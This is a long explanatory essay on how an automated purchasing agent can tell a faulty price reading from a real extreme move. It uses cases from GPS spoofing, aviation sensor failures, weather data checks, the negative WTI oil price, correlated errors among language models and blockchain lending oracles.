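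Jahshan Bhatti and Todd Humphreys studied the same weakness at sea in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* (2017). A ship's crew can predict its position from speed and heading, but ocean currents whose exact strength the crew doesn't know also push the ship. Bhatti and Humphreys found that an attacker can disguise false signals as the effect of slowly changing currents. For example, a false drift of half a knot looks like a half-knot current, and after four hours it puts the ship two nautical miles from where its crew believes it is. In a field experiment in the Mediterranean, they used this method to take control of a 65-metre yacht's course.

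Extra sensors help less than one might expect if the computer continually adjusts how much weight each one gets. *Drift with Devil* (Junjie Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on a positioning system for self-driving cars that combined satellite signals with laser scans and motion sensors. The attack first shifts the satellite position slightly and waits until the system's estimates from its other inputs become more uncertain. The false signal then gets more weight, and the attack rapidly increases the shift. Once the estimated position has moved far enough, the system's own outlier test starts to reject the correct laser readings. In tests on recorded driving data, with two-minute attacks and well-chosen settings, at least 97% of attempts to steer the car off the road succeeded.

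The most serious objection to weighing the evidence is that a corrupted estimate can make the test flag the accurate sensor. Fixed limits avoid this problem if their reference value doesn't change. An oil buyer that compares every price with the last invoice a person approved will notice a $150 fall whether it happens in one update or over a hundred. But it will also raise more false alarms as that invoice ages and the market moves away from it.

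A better defence is evidence that the attacker can't predict. *An INS Monitor to Detect GNSS Spoofers Capable of Tracking Vehicle Position* (Çağatay Tanıl and colleagues, 2018) describes a monitor that compares an aircraft's satellite position with its motion sensors and adds up the differences over time. Wind gusts constantly move the aircraft slightly, and a spoofer would have to reproduce each movement in the false signal. Tanıl and colleagues found that the monitor worked well unless the spoofer could track the aircraft with unrealistic accuracy and no delay. For an oil buyer, the nearest equivalent may be a private quotation from a broker with no oil to sell.

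### Which tests an agent can run as code

These methods are all old, and simple enough to run as ordinary programs outside the language model. They require different things from the operator.

| Test | What the program needs | Is one feed enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Range, freshness and consistency | Limits, a reliable clock and rules linking the figures | Yes |
| Residual | A forecast and the typical size of its gaps | Yes |
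| Cumulative sum | The same, plus a stored running total | Yes |
| Median of three | Two more feeds for the same price | No |
| Agreement between agents | At least four participants for one liar, or signed messages | Yes, but it needs several agents |
| Leaving out one reading at a time | At least two more readings than unknowns | Only if the feed carries enough related figures |

There are good reasons to have a program do the arithmetic instead of the model. A program applies the same threshold every time, and persuasive text in a tool's output can't change it. It can also store a running total for months, whereas a model that starts each morning with an empty conversation has no earlier readings to add up. The operator can run the program on last year's prices and count the false alarms before trusting it with any money.

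The program should sit inside the tool that places orders. If it only attaches a warning to the price, the model may buy anyway. If the ordering tool refuses any purchase based on a reading that failed the check, the model cannot place the order, and the operator can decide who may release it.

On Tuesday the range and freshness checks would pass. The residual test would fail with a value of 225, and the running total would jump from zero to 14.75, well past either limit. The program would block the order without establishing that the price is wrong. If the operator lets the model read more than the feed, it could then look for a report of an abolished tax, check that the report concerns refined sunflower oil, and send the purchasing manager what it found.

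## Can a fault be told from a real extreme event?

An agent that follows the feed would buy at Tuesday's $850, while a 10% limit or a rule to ask after a sudden fall would stop the order. An agent that weighs the evidence needs to know how likely a 15% fall is to be a fault, which the residual test doesn't measure. A test value of 225 means the reading would be very surprising if the forecast were sound. But faults are rare too, so the agent has to work out whether a fault or a real fall of that size is more likely. Procter & Gamble's 36% fall in 2010 looked like a glitch but came from real trades.

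### Two rare events

Suppose that faults occur once in 10,000 readings, and that half of them show a jump of more than 10%. Real jumps of that size occur once in 100,000 readings. A million readings will then contain 100 faults, 50 of them with a jump, and 10 real jumps. The probability that any one jump is a fault is

50 / (50 + 10) = 83%

Now a war or a pandemic makes real jumps 100 times as common, while the feed stays as reliable as before. A million readings contain 1,000 real jumps and the same 50 false ones:

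50 / (50 + 1,000) = 4.8%

The feed and the size of the jump are the same in both cases. If an operator chose a 10% limit in quiet years, the agent would raise 20 false alarms during the crisis for every fault it caught.

This result assumes that a crisis makes only real jumps more common. In the flash crash, trade reports began to arrive late just as prices were falling fastest, so faults can become more common too. If the crisis also made faults 20 times as common, there would be 1,000 false jumps and 1,000 real ones, and the probability that a given jump was a fault would be 50%.

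Operators will also struggle to measure these rates. If one reading in 100,000 is a real jump, a feed that updates every minute will have one about every ten weeks, so a year of records will contain about five. A feed that updates daily will have one about every 274 years.

### What each mistake costs

The agent also has to consider what it loses by being wrong. Let *p* be the probability of a fault, *A* the cost of acting on a false reading and *R* the cost of refusing a true one. Overriding is cheaper on average when *p* × *A* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *R*, which means when

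*p* > *R* / (*A* + *R*)

If *A* is 10 and *R* is 4, the threshold is 4/14, or about 29%. The agent should override the jump in quiet times, when *p* is 83%, and act on it in the crisis, when *p* is 5%. Each of the oil buyer's two possible mistakes costs $60,000, so its threshold is 50% and its decisions are the same. If the tanks were nearly empty, so that refusing a true price raised *R* to 90 while *A* stayed at 10, the threshold would be 90%. The agent should then buy even in quiet times, although the price is probably false.

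A hold that does little harm lowers the threshold. Suppose waiting an hour for the purchasing manager to find out the true price causes a loss of 0.2 when the reading is real and none when it is false. The agent should then hold whenever *p* is above 0.2/10.2, or about 2%, so it should hold in the crisis too. It never has a reason to refuse outright, because a delay causes a smaller loss than a refusal whatever *p* is. If suppliers are selling out and the hour's delay causes a loss of 1 instead, the threshold rises to 9%, and in the crisis the agent should buy at once. Delays often do more harm in a crisis, so an operator who estimates the loss from delay in a quiet year may set it too low.

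### Limits that throw away storms

Weather centres constantly have to decide whether an unusual reading is a fault or a real extreme. They compare new readings from barometers, thermometers and aircraft with a short-range forecast, and try to drop the wrong ones before using the rest to correct the forecast. Slides by Andrew Lorenc of the Met Office, Britain's weather service, describe how to calculate the chance that a reading is correct. In Lorenc's model, a small fraction of readings are corrupted and worthless, and the errors in the rest follow a bell curve. The further a reading is from the forecast, the less likely it is to be correct, because a corrupted reading can take any value while a good one is rarely far from the forecast.

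If faults and forecasts behaved like that, size would be a good sign of a fault. Tavolato and Isaksen (2014), in *On the use of a Huber norm for observation quality control*, examined 18 months of readings at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They found that the assumption about faults was wrong for almost every kind of instrument. It implies that enormous gaps between reading and forecast should be about as common as large ones, but the counts kept falling as the gaps grew. When they found the pattern that Lorenc's model predicts, it often came from a source with a systematic malfunction. Between March and May 2007, for example, some Chinese aircraft data reported above-freezing temperatures with a minus sign. The centre can identify a source like that from weeks of records and then exclude everything it sends.

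The forecast can also be wrong. Under the usual limits, the centre would reject a pressure reading that differed from the forecast by more than about 4 hectopascals. That is reasonable on most days, but near the middle of a violent storm the forecast may be off by more than that, and the limit then discards the readings that would have corrected the forecast.

Dee, Rukhovets and colleagues (2000), in *An adaptive buddy check for observational quality control*, describe a test that uses a reading's neighbours:

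1. Mark as suspect any reading more than two standard deviations from the forecast. In normal conditions this catches about 4.5% of good readings.
2. Predict what each suspect reading should be from the neighbours that are not suspect.
3. Measure how far those neighbours are from their own forecasts. If they are further off than usual, widen the tolerance.
4. Clear every suspect that is within the tolerance, treat it as a neighbour from then on, and repeat until the test clears no more.

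The test's tolerance is wider in a storm than in calm weather. Dee and colleagues tried it on the storm that hit Europe on 27 December 1999. It kept many readings that fixed tolerances would have excluded, and the resulting picture of the storm was much better. The neighbours provide an estimate of how much more common real jumps have become, a figure in the calculation above that the operator would otherwise have to guess. Without the first step, a few wild readings among the neighbours could widen the tolerance until every reading passes.

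An agent that sees only one price has no others to compare it with. Tavolato and Isaksen found that isolated weather stations with large errors were hard to identify. Their method, which the European centre adopted in 2009, gives outlying readings less weight instead of rejecting them. A buyer could do something similar by ordering 40 tonnes at the strange price instead of 400.

### Oil at minus $37.63

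On 20 April 2020 the price of US crude oil was negative. A range check that rejects negative prices would have thrown out this correct price, and Raz's exception for clear mistakes would seem to justify doing so.

The May futures contract for West Texas Intermediate (WTI), the main American grade, opened at $17.73 a barrel, according to the CFTC's *Trading in NYMEX WTI Crude Oil Futures Contract* (2020). It fell below zero at about 2:08 p.m., reached −$40.32 and settled at −$37.63. WTI futures had never traded below zero since their launch in 1983. The pandemic had cut demand for oil, and the storage tanks at Cushing, Oklahoma, were nearly full. The contract was due to expire the next day, and anyone still holding it would have to take delivery there.

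Nothing in past prices suggested that this could happen, but the exchange's owner, CME Group, had given notice. On 3 April, its *Changes to Price and Strike Price Eligibility Flags for Certain Energy Products* (2020) described a first technical step towards negative prices. Its *Testing Opportunities in CME's "New Release" Environment for Negative Prices and Strikes* (2020), dated 15 April, warned that some energy contracts could trade or settle below zero and said that CME's systems would keep working normally. Prices for natural gas in Texas and electricity in Europe had also gone negative in 2019.

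Interactive Brokers, the firm that later lost money on the false Berkshire Hathaway price, had started to test the necessary changes but had not yet made them for crude oil. The CFTC's *In the Matter of Interactive Brokers LLC* (2021) reports that the broker's market-data system treated the negative prices as errors and rejected them. Customers' screens didn't show them, and customers who owned the contracts could not enter orders to sell once the price was below zero. The credit system never received the negative prices, so it overvalued those customers' accounts and did not try to close positions it would normally have closed automatically.

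Interactive Brokers estimated that the customers lost more than $82.57 million. It compensated 272 of them, and the CFTC fined it $1.75 million. Besides the rejected prices, a flaw in the broker's margin system probably contributed to the size of the losses. The system checks that customers can afford their trades, but it had let them open more than three times as many contracts of one type as its usual requirements allowed.

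Whether −$37.63 was a correct price depends on its use. It was correct for valuing the contracts that Interactive Brokers' customers held, because the contract rules based their value on that price. It was a poor guide to the cost of oil in general, since every later month's contract settled above zero that day and the June contract settled at just over $20. Berkovitz (2020), in *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding the CFTC Staff Report*, complained that the CFTC's staff had failed to determine why the price plunged and diverged from the physical market. An agent buying crude for a refinery's summer needs would have been right to set the May price aside, but not one valuing a customer's May contracts.

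### Low ozone over Antarctica

The usual cautionary tale about automatic rejection concerns NASA. Gavin Schmidt admits in *What did NASA know?* (2017) that he told it repeatedly before checking it and finding it only partly true. In May 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a steep fall in springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay. A NASA satellite had been measuring ozone over all of Antarctica since 1978. According to the tale, its software threw out the low values as errors, and nobody at NASA knew about them until the British paper appeared.

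The software did flag any reading below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) attributes this to how the program converted the satellite's ultraviolet measurements into ozone amounts. It used 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, which ran from 200 to 650 units, and its results were unreliable far outside that range. The flag therefore marked a limit of the method and did not mean that the ozone was really higher. NASA kept the flagged data, so its scientists could process it again later.

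Because of a backlog of about nine months, NASA did not process the October 1983 readings until mid-1984. Bhartia and McPeters, who both worked at NASA, write that the team found the problem within hours. The team first suspected the instrument, which was well past its design life of one year, but soon ruled that out. It then compared the satellite's figures with those from a trusted station at the South Pole, which had reported about 300 units, roughly twice as much as the satellite.

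The satellite was right. The station's operators had apparently read the wrong channels on their instrument, and they later withdrew the figures. The NASA team had to wait for the station's readings from October 1984, which agreed with the satellite. The team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference that December, five months before the British paper came out.

Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own colleagues, but the December summary supports them. Farman was more critical of NASA. In an interview that a reader quotes beneath Gavin Schmidt's article, he said that the software was flagging about 70% of the October data and that nobody was looking. But he also thought that NASA knew by about January 1985. The accounts disagree about how attentive NASA was, but they agree that it knew before the British paper appeared in May.

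On this evidence, the delay came more from careful checking against a faulty backup source than from a crude limit. An agent that substituted the station's 300 units would have replaced a correct figure with a false one. NASA avoided that mistake by holding off, though it lost a few months. Its own data also contained a clue that the instrument was working. Readings outside the polar region were normal, and a failing sensor would more likely have gone wrong everywhere.

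### Five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a satellite system reported to a bunker near Moscow that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) think high clouds over a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors.

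Physics Today gives the small number of missiles as Petrov's main reason for doubting the alert. He had been trained to expect hundreds in an American attack, according to *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025). RFE/RL lists two other reasons: he did not entirely trust the satellite system, which was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Petrov also told the BBC (*Stanislav Petrov*, 2013) that the alert was suspiciously strong. It had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, and he was not sure that was possible.

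A simple limit on size would have been more likely to reject a report of five hundred missiles than a report of five, even though five was less believable as a real attack. Petrov compared the reading with what a real attack would look like, whereas a residual test would have compared it with the previous night's reading. The system was also new, which raised the base rate of faults, because equipment that has just entered service tends to fail more often.

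The missing radar confirmation is weaker evidence of a false alarm than it seems. Forden and colleagues estimate that the radars could give up to 15 minutes' warning of an attack, and the satellites perhaps 30, so the radars would have shown nothing for roughly the first 15 minutes even if the missiles were real. Petrov told the BBC that it took 23 minutes to be sure that nothing had happened, so he probably made his decision before the radars could have told him much. An agent can likewise give too much weight to missing confirmation if it rejects a price because no news report explains it, when reporters have had only two minutes to write one.

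The accounts also differ on what Petrov did. The BBC's article first says that he decided not to report the alert to his superiors, and later that he telephoned headquarters to report a malfunction. Forden and colleagues wrote that he took no action, and that the system may have sent the warnings to the General Staff by itself. Pavel Podvig, a coauthor, has since told Korducki that alerts did go up the chain automatically. He also said nobody would have launched anything on that information, because the Soviet leadership would have waited for nuclear explosions on its own territory. If so, Petrov gave a correct warning to people who could still check it, which is closer to stopping and asking than to overriding a source on his own.

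Thirty years later, Petrov put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50. One correct guess at those odds is little evidence of how well officers in that position would judge the next alarm.

### Signs that work better than size

A sign is useful if it appears much more often with faults than with real jumps, or the reverse. The table shows how much difference this makes, using the earlier figures and some invented percentages that are assumed to stay the same in a crisis. Of the false jumps above 10%, 60% are also above 20%, compared with 30% of the real ones. Related products, such as rapeseed and palm oil, move in the same direction in 80% of real jumps but only 5% of false ones. An old timestamp accompanies 40% of false jumps and 0.1% of real ones.

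| What the agent knows besides a jump above 10% | Probability of a fault in quiet times | Probability of a fault in the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 83% | 5% |
| The jump is above 20% | 91% | 9% |
| Related products moved too | 24% | 0.3% |
| Related products did not move | 96% | 19% |
| The timestamp is old | Over 99.9% | 95% |

With a threshold of 29%, learning that the jump is twice as large doesn't change either decision. Movement in related products reverses the decision in quiet times, and an old timestamp reverses it in the crisis.

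Stale data is a strong sign of a fault because a market shock does not make a clock run slow, although it can overload the computers that send the prices. An impossible value, such as a timestamp from next year, is an even stronger sign, but only if it really is impossible. Interactive Brokers' software treated a negative oil price as impossible when it had merely never happened before.

When the agent compares related quantities, it has to check how much each one changed as well as the direction. A record sunflower harvest should lower the price of sunflower oil a lot, rapeseed oil a little and steel not at all. An equal fall in all three would suggest a problem with the currency setting. The ozone readings fit the pattern of a real event because they were low across one region and normal elsewhere.

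A known cause is most convincing when someone announced it beforehand, as CME did with negative prices. Explanations found afterwards are less convincing, especially in a crisis, when some alarming news will always fit a false reading equally well. The cause also has to be large enough to explain the change. A rumour of a slightly better harvest doesn't account for a 15% fall overnight. A known cause can also count against a reading, for example when the publisher has given notice that it is moving its servers that morning.

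On Tuesday the timestamp is fresh and $850 is a possible price, so the agent has only the related products and the news left to check. If rapeseed and palm oil have also fallen by a few per cent, the figures in the table favour buying. If they haven't moved, the agent should hold. But the agent would read those prices from the same feed as the $850 price, so a fault that corrupted one may have corrupted the others.

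## Are the other sources independent?

Suppose the manufacturer also pays for a second feed, and on Tuesday that feed shows about $850 too. In the quiet-times example, a million readings contained 50 false jumps and 10 real ones. If the two feeds fail independently, both will show a false jump at the same time only about once in 400 million readings. The probability that Tuesday's fall is a fault would then drop from 83% to about 1 in 4,000.

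Now suppose that a tenth of the false jumps come from something that affects both feeds, such as a publisher from which both buy their data. A million readings then contain 5 false jumps that appear in both feeds, and the probability of a fault is

5 / (5 + 10) = 33%

The second feed still helps, but far less than its price tag suggests.

### How a shared cause changes the odds

Shared failures also make the median of three sensors less reliable. Suppose each sensor fails once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, any pair fails together once in a million uses. There are three pairs, so two sensors fail together about 3 times in a million. If a tenth of each sensor's failures come from an event that hits all the sensors at once, that event alone occurs 100 times in a million.

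| Sensors | Majority fails, per million uses, if failures are independent | Majority fails, per million uses, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 3 | 102 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 100 |

When sensors share some of their failures, adding a fourth and fifth sensor prevents only 2 failures in a million. Halving the fraction of failures that are shared, from a tenth to a twentieth, would prevent about 50 in a million.

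The table probably makes sensors whose faults share a cause look more reliable than they are. When two of three sensors fail, the median is misleading only if both err in the same direction, since otherwise the good reading lies between them. Independent faults will often be in opposite directions, but a common cause tends to push every sensor the same way.

### Two frozen sensors

Airliners use small vanes on the fuselage to measure the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The Airbus A320 has three of these vanes, and its computers normally stop the angle from getting that large.

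On 27 November 2008, XL Airways Germany flight 888T, an A320, was making a check flight required by a lease agreement. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the French investigators' final report, someone had rinsed the aircraft beforehand without shielding the sensors. Water got into at least two of the three and froze during the flight. Sensors 1 and 2 stuck at almost the same angle, according to the investigators' findings reproduced in Albright (2016).

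The A320's computers compare the three angles and reject one that differs too much from the others. Here the two frozen sensors agreed, so the computers rejected the one that worked. The crew then slowed the aircraft at a fairly low altitude as part of a test. *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* explains that they kept slowing down when the stall protection failed to activate at the expected speed. The aircraft stalled and fell into the Mediterranean, killing all seven people on board.

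### Two spikes, 1.2 seconds apart

Seven weeks earlier, one faulty unit had misled the computers of an Airbus A330 even though the other two worked. Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet towards Perth when one of its three air-data units, which process the sensors' measurements, began to send brief wrong values. ATSB's *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011), the official Australian report, sets out how the flight computers handled the angle of attack:

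1. Compare the three angles with their median 25 times a second. If one stays too far from the median for more than a second, ignore that unit for the rest of the flight.
2. In normal conditions, use the average of angles 1 and 2.
3. If angle 1 or 2 jumps too far from the median, keep the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
4. Then use the current average of angles 1 and 2 once, without comparing it with angle 3, and return to step 2.

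The first spike lasted less than a second, so the computers did not reject the unit. They held the old value for 1.2 seconds, and a second spike was present when the hold ended. Airbus's simulation reproduced the dive by averaging a false 50.6° with a correct 2.3°, which gives about 26°. The computers reacted as if the aircraft were close to a stall and pushed its nose down. The dive and a smaller one that followed injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew.

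Airbus avoided simply using the median because of where the sensors are mounted. Sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 sit close together on the right. If the aircraft slips sideways through the air, both right-hand sensors can be wrong in the same way and outvote the left one. A test flight in December 1991 showed this problem in the A340, and Airbus introduced the 1.2-second hold when it redesigned the logic. The redesign protected the aircraft from an error shared by two sensors but left it vulnerable to badly timed errors from a single unit.

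This logic is known to have caused a dive only once, on Qantas 72, in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. Airbus has since redesigned it. For an agent, the risk comes when it starts trusting the source again after a pause. An oil-buying agent has the same flaw if it pauses for ten minutes after a strange price and then accepts whatever price the feed shows next.

### One sensor when two were available

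The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a function called MCAS used only one at a time. MCAS automatically pushed the nose down when the measured angle was too high. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), found that MCAS was receiving data from only one sensor, which was faulty. A second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed the following March. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes the automated flight controls as an area of interest in both accidents.

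The original design also let MCAS activate repeatedly on one sensor's data, according to the US aviation regulator's review, quoted by the Senate Commerce Committee. Boeing's redesign compares both sensors. MCAS stays off if their readings differ by 5.5° or more while the wing flaps are retracted, according to Boeing's description in Satcom Guru (2019).

Boeing didn't need to know which sensor was wrong, because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. Similarly, when its tanks are full, the oil buyer can hold off buying if two feeds disagree. With the failure rates in the table, they would disagree about twice in 1,000 readings. An agent that can't safely stop needs a third source to break the tie.

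### Recovering from a wrong majority

On 5 November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors froze on an Airbus A321 flying from Bilbao as Lufthansa flight 1829, with 109 people on board. According to the German investigators' interim report, BFU (2015), their readings stuck at 4.2° and 4.6° within about a minute of each other. This did no harm at first, but the angle at which the stall protection activates falls as the aircraft flies faster, and during the climb it fell below the frozen readings. When the co-pilot switched off the autopilot, the protection lowered the nose, and soon the aircraft was descending at 4,000 feet a minute. About a minute into the dive, the computers rejected the third sensor, which was working, because its readings differed from those of the other two.

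The captain pulled the control stick back to level off, and had to keep pulling to stay level. The crew checked their airspeed against the values their handbook gave for the aircraft's pitch and engine power, but found no procedure that fitted the problem. They exchanged messages with technicians on the ground, who first suggested switching off unit 3 if necessary. Unit 3 had the working sensor, and switching it off changed nothing, so the crew turned it back on. The technicians then studied the three angles and realised that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. About 55 minutes after the dive began, the crew switched off unit 2. The computers had already rejected unit 3, so losing unit 2 made them change to a simpler mode without the stall protection, and the controls returned to normal.

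ATSB reports that Airbus had identified the risk of two units sending similar wrong angles at once, first for the A320 and then for the A330, where it calculated a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. The calculation relied on failure data from the units' manufacturers, which would probably not cover ice in two sensors on the same flight. Even a few failures with a shared cause can also make such a small probability much larger. If each unit sent a wrong angle once in 100,000 hours and the failures were independent, two units would do so in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. If one failure in 1,000 affected both units, it would happen once in 100 million hours.

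The Lufthansa flight is good evidence for leaving someone able to override a majority. The crew only had to stop the computers from acting on the false angle, not work out the true one. A month later, Airbus and the European regulator made switching off two units the official procedure. Being able to override helped because the crew and technicians had other evidence, including airspeed and two angle readings that had not moved. The pilots at Perpignan, by contrast, did not know that their sensors had frozen.

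An operator can give a purchasing manager the same kind of switch. It should let the manager remove a feed from the comparison without having to supply a correct price.

### Copies that look like confirmation

An AI agent that searches the web for support can mistake copies for separate sources. Suppose the oil buyer finds five articles reporting that a government has abolished its export tax, and a reporter who checks is ten times as likely to publish the story if it is true as if it is false. If all five reporters checked separately, their articles would multiply the odds that the story is true by 10⁵, or 100,000. If four of them only rewrote the fifth's article, the odds would go up just tenfold.

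Identical quotations or the same odd mistake can show that articles were copied, but a language model can reword an article well enough to hide both. A better check is to trace each article to whoever claims to have seen the decree. Five articles that all lead back to one anonymous post provide no more evidence than the post alone.

Data vendors may also depend on each other or on a shared source. Two of them may resell prices from one publisher under different names, or one may switch to the other's data without telling customers when its own supply fails. Two feeds may also calculate their prices from the same market, so that a wrong price on one crypto exchange, for example, reaches a lending program through both.

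### Models that make the same mistakes

The operator might instead ask a second language model whether $850 is plausible. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. One had 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the other had 349 models and 12,032 questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%.

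Models from the same company had more errors in common. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. An operator who upgrades both models will therefore see fewer mistakes, but the models will share a larger proportion of those that remain.

Even unrelated models can share wrong answers more often than random guessing would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) suggests this as a frequent cause of the shared errors it found, where failing models chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Whatever the cause, voting didn't improve on the best single model, which scored 90.5%, compared with 84.3% for a majority vote of 15 models.

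Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers a set of mathematics problems. On 17 of the 330 problems that every model attempted, or 5.2%, all 67 were wrong. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%. With 17 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but Chen's explanation is the same as for the sensors. If a fraction π of problems defeats every model, and each model fails on the rest independently with probability *a*, the chance that all *m* models fail is

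π + (1 − π) × *a*ᵐ

With π at 5% and *a* at 30%, three models all fail on 7.6% of problems, and ten all fail on 5.0%. Adding models can't bring the rate below π. Question format also affects how often all the models fail. When Chen gave the models 79 science questions as multiple choice, at least one model got each question right, but every model failed on 10 of them when the options were removed. An agent's questions about prices usually have no answer options either.

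Models that all fail may still give different wrong answers, and that disagreement would at least warn an agent to hold. For numbers, even that warning is unreliable. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared the numerical estimates of 15 small models and found that they tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. The average correlation was 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. A standard formula, which *Hidden Clones* (2026) applies to families of related models, converts *n* votes with correlation *r* into an equivalent number of independent ones:

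*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With *r* at 0.65, the 15 models are worth roughly one and a half.

A second model can still help when the two models share some errors. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write 48 versions of the same program and ran each on a million test inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Taking the majority of three versions still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, though independent failures at the original rate would have left fewer than one. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which suggests that unclear instructions are another common cause of error an operator can remove. If an operator asks for "the price of sunflower oil" without specifying whether the oil is refined,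 two different models may both look up the wrong grade.

Using different models helps somewhat. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), voting among programs written by different models achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30%.

### How to test for independence

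Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that independence is a property of a pair of sources, and that an operator should measure it rather than infer it from the vendors' names. Two models from different companies may share training data, tools and instructions. An operator can ask four questions about any pair.

**Does each source make its own measurement?** Two feeds that report the same exchange's closing price provide only one measurement. A broker's quotation for an actual delivery of the same grade of oil is a new measurement. The Lufthansa crew's airspeed reading was useful because it did not come from the frozen vanes.

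**Does a different organisation run each source?** The operator should find out who can change the number each source reports, including owners, contractors and anyone with a password. This matters most for tampering, because one stolen login can compromise every feed it opens.

**Does each source use different software?** On Qantas 72, a single faulty unit sent wrong values for every flight parameter, so the pilots could not have used its airspeed to check its altitude. The agent's own tools can also introduce a shared error. If one program converts two price feeds from euros to dollars, a bug in it will corrupt both prices.

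**Have the sources disagreed before?** Two feeds that have matched to the cent for a year are probably one feed. Small disagreements are only weak evidence of independence, since two sensors can differ slightly on every ordinary flight and still freeze together. A better test is to find the days when one feed was known to be wrong and check what the other showed. The operator can then divide the rate at which both were wrong by the product of their separate error rates. Independent feeds score about 1, while two sensors that each fail once in 1,000 readings and share a tenth of those failures would score about 100. The test needs a long record because joint failures are rare. Those two sensors would fail together about once in 10,000 readings, which is a week of data from a feed that updates every minute and 27 years from a daily one.

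Ghanem proposes a quicker version of this ratio for a model that checks another model's work. The operator plants wrong prices and counts how many the checker misses, then counts how many of the first model's own mistakes it misses. If the checker misses 5% of the planted errors and 20% of the first model's own, the ratio is 4, and testing with planted errors alone would have made the checker look much better than it is. With three or more sources, the operator also has to count how often all of them fail at once, because, as Chen proves, that can't be calculated from the figures for pairs.

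If the record is too short to show how often the sources share errors, the operator can work out how common shared errors would have to be to change the decision. On Tuesday, with both feeds at $850 and nobody to ask, the oil buyer should refuse only if a fault is more likely than not. In quiet times, a fault is that likely only if more than a fifth of false jumps appear in both feeds.

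## Automated lending programs that had to act on a wrong price

An operator who finds a reasonably independent second feed still has to decide when the agent should switch to it and when to switch back. Some of the most detailed written rules for this are in lending programs on blockchains, which are shared ledgers maintained by many computers. The larger programs hold hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and anyone can read their code.

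A borrower deposits collateral, usually a cryptocurrency, and borrows tokens worth less than the collateral. A program on a blockchain can't look up a price on a website, so it relies on an oracle, a price feed that another organisation writes to the blockchain. If, at that price, the collateral is worth too little for the debt, the program liquidates the loan without anyone reviewing the decision first. Liquidation usually means letting someone else repay the debt and take the collateral at a discount.

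Suppose a program requires collateral worth at least 110% of the debt. A borrower who owes $8,000 against $10,000 of ether, the main currency of the Ethereum blockchain, keeps the collateral unless its value falls below $8,800. If the price feed is 15% too low, the program values the ether at $8,500, and the borrower loses collateral that was adequate. A price that is too high hurts the lenders instead. If the feed shows ether at twice its real price, someone can deposit $10,000 of it, borrow about $18,000 and never repay the loan.

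Holding is riskier for a lending program than for the oil buyer, because a program that stops liquidating loans during a real crash can end up with debts that exceed their collateral.

### Liquity's first version

Liquity is a lending program whose first version went live in April 2021. Nobody can change its code, so its developers had to write a response to every failure of the price feed in advance. Pardoe (2021), in *Price Oracles in Liquity*, describes the result. The designated source is a feed from Chainlink, the largest provider, and the backup source is a feed from Tellor. The program applies these rules:

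1. If Chainlink doesn't respond, or sends a price of zero or an impossible timestamp, use Tellor.
2. If Chainlink's price is more than four hours old, use Tellor. Chainlink normally updated whenever the price moved by 0.5%, and after three hours if it had not.
3. If the price changes by more than 50% between two consecutive Chainlink updates, look at Tellor. If the two feeds are close, treat the change as real and stay with Chainlink. If they aren't, use Tellor.
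4. Return to Chainlink when both feeds are working and their prices are less than 5% apart.
5. If both feeds fail, keep the last good price.

The third rule uses a fixed limit but also weighs evidence, because a jump past the limit only makes the program compare the two feeds. If ether really lost 60% of its value between two updates and both feeds showed it, the program would accept the new price. It would also accept Tuesday's $850 for sunflower oil without checking the backup, since a 15% fall is well below the limit.

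The exact tests appear in code on Etherscan, a website for inspecting Ethereum programs. The code belongs to Threshold, a project that adapted Liquity's price feed and kept the same three numbers. It measures a jump against the larger of the two prices, so the price has to more than halve or more than double. (A comment in the code still gives the 5% rule as 3%.)

The code has two weaknesses that the plain description omits. It compares Chainlink's latest price with the previous one, and it does so only when somebody uses the program. If Chainlink published two false prices in a row before anyone used the program, it would compare them with each other and find no jump. Comparing the new price with the last one the program had accepted would avoid this.

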